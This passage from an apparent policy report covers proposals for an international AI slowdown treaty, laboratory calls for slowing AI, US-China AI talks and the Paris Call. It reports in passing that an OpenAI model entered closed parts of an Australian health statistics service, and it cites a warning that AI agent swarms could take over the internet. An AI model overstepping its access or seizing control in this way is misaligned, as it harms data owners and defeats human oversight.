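An agreement could also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that without an agreement, a private company would probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

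This is a better answer for an American worried about Silicon Valley than for a government in Tokyo or Brasília, which would be giving two rivals a say over its computing power. Argentina's complaint that the nuclear treaty disarmed the disarmed would apply here too. The 15-seat council would ease this problem but make decisions slower. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because fewer countries would have to approve each change, which matters when one new algorithm could make the limits obsolete.

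Scher and colleagues admit that inspection would expose secrets. Under the annotated draft, a country planning a training run between the two limits must hand over all its training code and let inspectors see the data under supervision. The agency could share what it learned only if it found a violation. American officials raised the same objection to inspecting biological laboratories in 2001, though chips are easier to inspect than germs. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms will eventually show whether the chips are training a model or only running one, which would reduce the need for visits, but for now inspectors would need constant physical access.

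### The laboratories ask for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for an immediate slowdown, warning that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei had thought in January that stopping or greatly slowing AI was unrealistic, and still opposed a pause in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call and that Elon Musk endorsed it.

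The proposals came with conditions. Anthropic promised to act alone only on giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised similar access. Amodei wanted democracies to agree on safety standards and then coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. Heck also wanted to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would withhold the benefit that the treaty designs would offer Beijing for joining.

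The investor Chamath Palihapitiya doubted Amodei's motives, saying he was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Berkowitz noted that it is hard to imagine companies holding back with so much money at stake, especially if they can't be sure that competitors will too. The companies can abandon their promises whenever they choose. More than 1,100 AI laboratory staff signed a statement in 2026, but it doesn't bind their employers.

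President Trump resisted calls for an AI slowdown on the grounds that it would help China catch up, according to *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026). The United States proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that could affect national security.

### What the United States and China agreed

The US and Chinese governments had not held direct talks on AI safety since May 2024. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that they agreed to resume talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. They held a first dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

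Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week produced a formal announcement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which match closely. The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Beijing called it AI.

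In mid-November the channel was still mostly a promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning. In June an OpenAI model got into parts of an Australian health statistics service that were closed to the public, and the published terms don't show whether Washington would have to tell Beijing if a model did the same to a Chinese system. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Bessent expected the November talks to cover pre-release safety checks and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither.

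By then, the governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the main result on AI concerned its military use. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement doesn't limit how capable a model either country may train.

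China's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle it. China has said it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside its dialogue with the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Xi's words are weak evidence against the claim that China would never slow down, because he has not had to give anything up.

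That same week the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including those on foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China was ordering few of them while it built up its own industry. If China succeeds, access to US chips will be a much weaker reason for it to join a slowdown. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs could strain the improving relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

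### Wider calls, and what binds anyone

France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the text asks for outside testing "where appropriate" and for shared warnings of serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The pledge against anti-satellite missile tests also lacked two of the governments that matter most. Two of the leading laboratories did sign the Paris Call, so the companies' signatures may matter more than the governments'.

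On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, gave governments a year to develop a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He can propose a treaty but can't require any country to negotiate one. China's preference for the UN might help, but Trump had rejected global regulation four days earlier.

None of these calls, pledges or summit agreements legally binds a government to slow AI development. The November chip restrictions legally bind American exporters, but they are meant to keep China behind, not to bring it into an agreement.

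Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. An incident channel with agreed criteria and staff would fit the first stage. Limits on training come later, and neither the United States nor China has offered any.
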